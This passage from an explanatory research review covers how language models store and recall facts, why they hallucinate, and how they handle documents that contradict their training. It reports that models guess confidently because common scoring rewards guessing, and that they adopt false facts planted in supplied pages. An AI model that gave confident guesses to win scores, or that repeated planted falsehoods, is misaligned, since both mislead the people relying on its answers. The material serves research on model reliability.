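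Thinking also helps because related facts make the answer easier to produce. Without thinking, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its thinking, removed the one that gave the answer, and put the rest in a new prompt with thinking switched off. The model answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

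When a model recalls facts in its thinking, it is doing a form of retrieval in which it writes the documents itself and has no outside source to check them against. On SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of attempts ended in a correct answer when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained between attempts at the same question. Choosing only attempts whose recalled facts passed a web search check would have raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

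Models don't yet use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a simple cue raised the recall of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 1.1 points on trivia questions and 1.3 points on real search queries. The same cue lowered scores on mathematics problems in three models.

### Testing whether the fact is there

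Another way to look for a fact that a model stores but doesn't recall is to supply the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 open models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. On answers of at least two tokens, it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

Supplying the first token also hints at the answer. Someone who has no idea where the 1900 Olympics took place might guess Paris if told that the city starts with P. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct start with an incorrect one of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely. The model continued the correct start with more confidence in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the weights store some information about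 some of the answers, but it is too weak to show that most of the corrected errors were failures of recall.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave models definitions and asked for the word. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". When told that the word began with *u*, it answered correctly 20 times out of 20. Across six models, for English words they had failed to produce in this way, giving the first letter raised the success rate from 11.2% to 61.6%, and giving a wrong letter lowered it to 4.8%. When the team tried the method on 300 facts that weren't about words, it worked for only 2%. This result doesn't contradict the other study, because a letter carries less information than a token and requiring 21 failures removes the easiest cases. But it suggests that results about finding words may not extend to facts about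 the world.

Fine-tuning can also reduce recall while leaving recognition intact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a specialized subject lowered its TriviaQA score from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. The exams test different facts from TriviaQA, so these results can't show that the lost answers remained in the weights.

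WikiProfile has a similar difficulty because it measures encoding only by what a model writes. Its passages, which average about 100 words, may help a strong model guess facts it hasn't encoded. The fact-selection process rejected answers that looked guessable, and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal every answer. Running the same test on facts from after a model's training would show how many answers it can guess from context. The figures also cover only Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in training, and the share of encoded facts may be much lower for sources that few models were trained on.

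Researchers would have to look inside the model to determine whether a particular failure is one of storage or access. Xia and colleagues point out that a model given a letter as a cue might retrieve a stored word or search for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. Detecting the target word in the model's internal vectors before it receives the cue would help distinguish retrieval from search.

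A second test is to disable the weights a model needs to answer where Oasis first played. If one record serves both directions, the model should also become unable to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found sets of weights that were necessary and sufficient for one fact in one kind of task, and specific to that fact and task. Its experiments covered well-known facts that models could already produce in every format tested. If less familiar facts also have separate entries for separate tasks, a failure of recall may also be a failure of storage, because a model could have the entry used to complete a Wikipedia sentence but lack the one used to answer a question.

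## Answers with no record behind them

A model that never stored a fact, or can't recall it, usually answers anyway. Unlike a database, it has no separate search step that can return nothing. "I don't know" is one possible continuation alongside all the specific answers. Asking the model to leave unknown answers blank doesn't reliably work either, as the invented characters in GPTKB showed.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to pretraining, which produces a model that guesses, and to the usual ways of scoring models, which reward guessing.

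### Generating and classifying

The argument about pretraining began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and Vempala proved that when facts follow no pattern, a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at roughly the rate at which such facts are missing from its training text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same idea applies to the probabilities a model gives to statements.

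The 2025 paper extends this to errors in general by comparing two tasks. One is to generate a valid text, and the other is to tell valid texts from errors. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. In the classification test, half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of items the model misclassifies and $\text{err}$ is the probability that it generates an error, then

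$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their share of the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately.

1. Suppose the classifier accepts an error. That error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.
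2. Suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts. A calibrated model gives all the texts below the threshold, taken together, about the probability they have in training. The valid ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must go to errors.

A person's birthday has 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong. If the model has never seen the birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{class}} = 1/2$. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

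### Facts that appear only once

Applying the bound to a whole collection of text requires knowing how many facts are missing from it. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the facts that are present. Suppose ten statements give people's birthdays. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two are singletons, each about a person who appears only once. The estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is the share of singletons, which is 20%. Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the method is accurate for large samples.

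A base model, which has had only pretraining, imitates this text. It states birthdays for unseen people about as often as the source does, but it has to guess the dates. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The number of facts that appear once is only an estimate of how many others are missing, and those facts aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

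The exact theorem, for $N$ training examples and a singleton rate $s$, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. With $s = 0.2$, 364 wrong dates, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With one million examples, it is under 8%, so the 20% figure needs a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that is calibrated and errs at no more than about the singleton rate, which means the bound can't be raised much.

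Country capitals appear many times in any large collection, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound allows perfect answers. Models rarely get capitals wrong. For rare facts, a real model may do much worse than the bound, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of repetitions to store facts at full capacity.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes error-free training text, a single way of writing each fact, and questions that occur as often in use as in training. Dropping these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. Dropping that assumption could lower the rate, because a model can get an unseen fact right if it follows from facts in the training text. In 2023, Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts.

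A model can avoid hallucinating despite the bound if it can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it fits the training text badly, so its $\delta$ is large and the bound doesn't guarantee a minimum rate of hallucination. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, but later training doesn't have to. Cleaning the training text and adding admissions of ignorance to it wouldn't be enough to prevent hallucination, because the theorem still applies to such text.

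Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that calibration isn't the real cause. They work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting and look only at how often a model produces statements absent from its training text. If at most $K$ statements are true and $U$ is the set of unseen ones, they prove that the expected share of falsehoods among the model's new statements is at least

$$1 - \frac{K}{|U|}.$$

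Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so this is close to 1 whether or not the model is calibrated.

The proof requires every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true, given the training text. That assumption rules out derived answers, since it would make "Houston" as likely as "Austin" in the Dallas example. Das and Srivastava tested their result with programs that choose each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a program's output was new, the more often human and AI judges said it couldn't be a review. But these programs can hardly derive anything, and the judges weren't checking facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models.

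Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the original bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Its coefficients varied a great deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data, and they treat the bound as a qualitative relationship. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model so that it concentrated probability on well-learned facts, and it hallucinated less.

Invented references are harder to explain with the singleton account. Authors publicize their work, so most titles appear on several pages, yet models have been notorious for making titles up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is a poor way to represent such facts and less reliable than a database of titles. Failures of recall probably contribute too. The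 bound explains why some false answers are unavoidable in a base model, but most of the false answers people see may have other causes.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also argue that this hasn't fully worked because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

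A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats declining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one earns one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when an error would be serious.

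They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The table gives percentages of questions.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Told that errors cost nothing | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Told that errors cost nothing | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

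Without instructions about guessing, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

GPT-5-mini correctly answered about 43% of the questions it chose to answer without instructions. The instruction made it answer about 62 percentage points more of the whole set, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 points, so it was right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it had previously declined.

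The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered twice and declined if the answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would hurt it on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With a stated penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. But stating a penalty didn't make models cautious enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question. The experiment shows which methods each kind of scoring favors, but not how much of the guessing in today's models came from leaderboards.

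Developers can also train models with a reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to favor the better ones. A moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Scoring has begun to change too, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

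### Signals of what a model knows

GPT-5-mini could hardly have declined so selectively without some internal signal of which facts it had. Lindsey and colleagues found such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same method as for the Dallas question. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize, the default features stay active and the model declines. When the team artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

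This circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one he hadn't written. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Changing these features could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. Unlike a database query, which checks for the particular row, the signal reflects whether the entity is familiar.

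Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models still answer when such a signal is present. Before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

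A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans toward answering. In ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ also helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since it was higher for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

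The team then looked for the parts of each network that shifted $\Delta$ and found that a median of 5.2% did. Parts in earlier layers pushed the model toward answering, and parts in later layers pushed it away from answering, often too weakly. Amplifying the later parts a thousandfold left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged. A small added network that read the activity of all these parts did better, making the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than $\Delta$ alone.

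Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and answers when the subject is familiar, while in these models the tendency to answer comes first. The difference may come from their training or from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer, such as ones that have no definite answer or depend on a document that was removed. A model might recognize such questions from their form, without having to notice that it lacks a particular fact, such as one chemist's birthplace.

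Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, tested the signal on specific claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Their method, INTRA, runs a claim through a model and takes the internal vectors from the middle third of its layers. A simple classifier for each of these layers estimates the probability that the claim is true, and INTRA combines the estimates in a weighted sum. In a comparison of 18 methods on nine datasets and three models, methods that used internal vectors often beat those that used only the probabilities of the claim's words, and INTRA performed best on average. However, INTRA needs claims labeled true or false for training, and classifiers of this kind often do worse on unfamiliar subjects. Its score also can't distinguish a stored fact from a claim that resembles true ones, so it doesn't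 provide provenance.

### Wrong answers in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis tests whether models can answer difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software, and whether they decline when they don't know the answer. A model scores 100 if every answer is right, −100 if every answer is wrong, and zero if right and wrong answers are equally common. Declining carries no penalty. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

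Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its answers are not the safest to rely on. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answers 22% of the questions wrongly and declines or partly answers the other 10%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. That rate and Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers the rest.

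A model can also have a low rate of wrong answers because it attempts very few questions. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Among more capable models, Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 4%. A comparison with a database should include the rates of both wrong and correct answers, because an empty result is useful only if the program also finds the rows that exist.

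### Whether hallucination and generalization are the same process

Chollet's account of interpolation and Das and Srivastava's theorem suggest that a model's falsehoods and its useful new answers come from the same source. A model that only repeated true training text would produce neither. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text.

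There is good evidence for separating answers that have no record behind them by the kind of question. A model can produce a correct new answer when its training text determines that answer. Ruis and colleagues found that a model can solve a new arithmetic problem with a learned method, and the training statements determined where City 50337 was. When the training text doesn't determine the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, the model must guess.

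The same machinery could still produce both, with the outcome depending only on how much relevant information the text contained. The abstention results suggest that the decision to answer, at least, is partly separate. An added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7% without any change to its weights. In the experiments that rewarded "I don't know", a moderate reward reduced errors on mathematics problems, whose answers are mostly derived, without destroying the ability to solve them. It did reduce accuracy somewhat, however, and a mathematics score doesn't show whether a model has become less likely to combine facts.

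A more direct test would train a model on puzzles like City 50337 and on names whose birthdays appear nowhere, then reward it for declining. If it stopped guessing birthdays but still located the city, training could separate guessing from inference in practice. If it began to decline both, its internal signal would reflect whether it had seen an answer, not whether it could work one out.

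## When supplied text contradicts the weights

A system can often keep a model from guessing by putting a document with the answer in its prompt. But the document may contradict what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. A database avoids this problem because an update replaces the old value. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina were the men's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has learned that Argentina are the champions, and a news report in its prompt can name Spain without changing the weights.

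### Creating a conflict on purpose

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, created conflicts on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news.

1. They collected web pages and had GPT-4o write questions that the pages answer, 1,294 in all.
2. They asked each model the question without the page and recorded its answer.
3. They changed the answer in the page. They multiplied doses by anything from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones.
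4. They asked again with the altered page in the prompt, and checked whether the new answer matched the page, the model's unaided answer or neither.

One question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House of Representatives committee. The correct answer is 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 when it had no page to read. It changed its answer to 1976 when given a page with that date, and to 1965 when the page gave that false date instead. When the page gave 1899 or 2053, it answered 1975 again.

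When GPT-4o's unaided answer was right and the supplied text was false, it gave the text's answer 60.8% of the time and its own 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus gave the text's answer 31.3% of the time and its own 58.5% of the time. When the text was right and the unaided answer was wrong, both models switched to the text's answer about 90% of the time. It is important to test both situations, because a model that ignored everything in its prompt would get a perfect score on a test that used only false texts.

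### Early results that seemed to disagree

Researchers first studied supplied text as a source of help. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) added Wikipedia text to the fill-in sentences of the LAMA test. BERT-large's first choice was right 30.5% of the time with no added text, 42.8% with a paragraph from a search program, and 63.6% with a passage chosen to be about the right subject. A passage about another subject that contained a plausible wrong answer barely changed accuracy (30.0%) when a marker separated it from the question. Without the marker, accuracy fell by 12.4 points.

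Those misleading passages didn't contradict anything BERT had learned. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues created contradictions by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues instead used fluent passages written to support a false answer. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the first study but followed the passage about 96% of the time in the second.

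Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that a swapped name doesn't fit the rest of the passage. If an article moves the Space Needle to Paris but still mentions the view of Puget Sound, the contradiction is easy to detect. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coherence.

Fouilhé and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing both kinds of text on the same 31 models. Replacing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the same falsehood made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. They also inserted unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, but lowered it in some other models, by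 as much as 39 points. Extra length alone therefore doesn't explain why the coherent passages increased false answers in every model.

### Size, popularity and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues studied 31 models from four families, ranging in size from 124 million to 32 billion weights. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Other prompts covered athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and countries' official languages.

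Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. The overall rank correlation between size and this tendency was 0.53 (1 would be a perfect match). This is partly because larger models store more facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name any book's author even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no remembered answer to give. The correlation was weakest for questions about capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which all but the smallest models could answer well.

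The popularity of a fact has a less consistent effect. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found that models were more likely to keep the remembered capital if the country appeared often in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 of their 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. They suggest that Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, may store facts about even rarely mentioned countries well. However, they estimated popularity from general word frequencies, which may not match those in Qwen3's training data.

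The wording of the prompt mattered far more. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it had learned in training when asked in the standard question-and-answer format, but it gave that capital 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Repeating the false statement once made Pythia models of every size prefer it in 85–97% of cases, although a second copy adds no evidence.

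Supplying more documents can make a model less likely to adopt a false answer from one of them. GPT-4o adopted the false answer from an altered page 58.2% of the time, but only 38.3% of the time when Wu and colleagues added four other documents on similar subjects.

Fouilhé and colleagues had all the models continue plain text without chat formatting, and mostly judged them on the first ten tokens of their output. This keeps the comparison fair but gives little evidence of how a chatbot would treat a document.

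### Instructions to trust one source

Jeripity Venkata tested five chat models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. A false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director, preceded each question. In a second version, the model first answered the question and then was given the false sentence in the same conversation. A third version used 100 of the questions and told the model which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

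| Model | False sentence only | After answering unaided | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The subject's popularity made a clear difference once a model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the obscure subjects and 71.0% of the well-known ones. But even GPT-5.5 had answered only 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of these conflicts its original answer was also wrong. Those errors don't fully explain the switching, because when the prompt merely reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it adopted the false one 98.2% of the time even for questions it had answered correctly.

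These rates seem to conflict with the finding that larger models rely more on memory. Training after pretraining probably accounts for much of the difference, because developers teach chat models to use the documents users supply. But its effect varies between developers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that such training made Qwen3 models 12.7 points less likely to give the remembered answer, but made the instruction-trained versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 models 20.9 points more likely to do so.

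Instructions to ignore supplied text work less well when the contradicting text is credible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions whose competing answers were each supported by a real source. They identified the answer a model favored, then supplied passages for or against it. Told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and 33.7% when a plausible passage did. An implausible passage might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

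Models also sometimes failed to follow the opposite instruction, to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model. Jeripity Venkata's models always followed that instruction, perhaps because copying a director's name from one sentence is easier than interpreting a whole passage. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy the relevant sentence, contradictions made little difference.

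### Copying and recalling inside the network

Attention layers are made up of heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads can copy "London" from the prompt, and others can help bring up "Warsaw" from what the model learned about Poland. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each head favors one answer over the other. If head $h$ adds the vector $o_h$ to the model's running total, and $u_w$ is the vector that the model uses to score the word $w$, then the head's direct contribution is

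$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot u_{\text{London}} - o_h \cdot u_{\text{Warsaw}}.$$

A positive number favors the answer in the prompt, and a negative one favors the remembered answer.

In Pythia 1.4B, one of the 384 attention heads strongly promoted memorized capitals over those given in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues reversed and slightly weakened the head's output, the share of answers copied from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorized answers only to 50%.

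This head mostly promotes geographical words and isn't a general switch between the two sources. The same adjustment failed on a wider set of facts, such as which company developed the Apple A5 chip. There, the model gave fewer answers from either source and more invalid ones.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can reverse. In Google's Gemma 2B, switching off one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points when the contradiction was a single sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when the contradiction was a coherent passage. The effects of switching off several heads could also cancel out. With coherent passages, switching off the most useful head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 12%, and switching off the best three raised it to 24%, but switching off the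 best ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues think that a change in an early layer alters what later heads receive, and so what they do. Their method uses only heads whose effect is consistent across types of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' normal outputs, then adds scaled copies of those outputs during a second run.

Some apparent recall may also be copying. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that in 62.3% of the sentences in one commonly used test set, the subject contains the correct answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". The paper also proposes testing heads that seem to suppress falsehoods by putting the true answer in the prompt instead of a false one. If strengthening such a head then makes the model less accurate, the head suppresses copying in general, whether or not the copied text is true.

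Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, shifted the balance without choosing heads. They recorded a model's internal vectors for sentences that merely mention a wrong answer and for sentences that assert it about the subject. The difference between the two averages, $v$, gives a direction from copying toward recall. Adding a multiple of it to the model's vector $h$ at some token,

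$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

encourages recall if $\alpha$ is positive and copying if it is negative.

A push of $\alpha = -3$ was enough to induce copying, worked at several places in the prompt and barely affected fluency. Inducing recall took $\alpha = 30$, which worked only when applied at the false answer and made the output less fluent. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce, in that it takes a smaller push and has milder side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the push toward recall succeeded up to 66% of the time, compared with at most 38% for the push toward copying. When recall returned, the model's attention to the false answer fell sharply and its attention to the subject of the question increased.

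Another way to test attention's role is to compare models with and without it. State-space models such as Mamba carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at individual tokens. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), nine attention models repeated a false fact planted in a 31-line text 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for five state-space models. Poor memory for the text doesn't obviously explain the gap, since one Mamba model repeated a planted true fact in all 14 cases where it hadn't already learned the fact. That is a small sample, but looking back at the exact words seems to make models more likely to copy them.

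### When to follow the passage

A model should follow the passage when the fact has changed, as with the World Cup, but not when the passage is false. Google's AI summaries once included advice to put glue on pizza, presumably drawn from a joke or a mistaken web page.

How good a policy it is depends on how often the passages are right. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is correct, and that it is the passage's answer in a fraction $q$ of conflicts. From Wu and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o would be right in a fraction

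$$0.903q + 0.327(1-q)$$

of conflicts. A program that always copied the passage would be right in a fraction $q$, which is higher once $q$ exceeds about 77%. For Claude Opus, the threshold is about 86%. With a carefully maintained collection of documents, then, the more skeptical model could do worse than simple copying, and on the open web it could do much better.

Ideally, a model would compare how reliable its unaided answer is with how reliable its answer is after reading a page. Wu and colleagues found that models copied less from the page when their unaided answers had high probabilities, so they already do this to some extent. The researchers then tried using the probabilities to choose between the two answers. Models were nearly always confident after reading a page, so the best version ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced under the same conditions,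 with or without a page. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from copying false pages fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases, while errors from ignoring true ones rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

The facts that change most may be the hardest to correct with supplied text. Augenstein found that supplied text was least persuasive for facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted a model's resistance better than popularity did. This is a problem for systems that retrieve documents to keep a model current. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry. But a film's director doesn't change however often its entry is edited, so that test could hardly have detected an effect.

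In some tasks, the model should follow the supplied text even if it is false. For example, developers often have one model grade another's answers against a reference. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that says people can treat a toothache at home and then recommends motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was yes. A model answered yes in effect but repeated the dangerous advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because of that advice, although its task was only to check whether the answer matched the reference. On 50 such examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

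### Whether the text is enough

A retrieved passage can also be relevant without answering the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the text to be true, so a page with a false answer can count as sufficient.

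Models can judge fairly well whether the supplied text is sufficient to answer a question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. However, models often answered even when the text wasn't sufficient. With retrieved text, the share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% to 52%, and the share that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, but models also gave many wrong answers based on insufficient text.

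The leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which the supplied text was insufficient, so refusing all such questions would be too strict. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. Among the answers the system did give, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%.

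### Answers that combine both sources

When the retrieved text was insufficient, some correct answers combined information from the passage with information from the model's weights. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the role had to come from the weights. The answer combined facts from two sources, like a database join, but a citation could point only to the passage.

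When supplied text directly contradicts a model's weights, the model may give an answer that neither supports. On the question about Frank Thompson Jr., GPT-4o answered 1975 unaided, but 1977 when given an altered page that said 1987. When Meta's Llama 3 had been right unaided and the page was false, it gave an answer from neither source 26.3% of the time.

A careful answer to a conflict would report both claims and where each came from. Sun and colleagues gave models two contradictory passages and credited responses that presented both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible, so it often left something out or made an error.

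Running the model again is the most direct way to find out whether an answer came from the passage or the weights. If the model's unaided answer differs from the passage's, the final answer usually shows which source it used. If the two match, the tester has to change the passage and ask again. A model that repeats the altered value is copying, and one that keeps the original can produce it without the passage. The alteration must be believable, since GPT-4o accepted 1965 but not 1899 for the same event. Longer answers need a separate test for each claim, because one sentence can take a name from the passage and a date from the weights.

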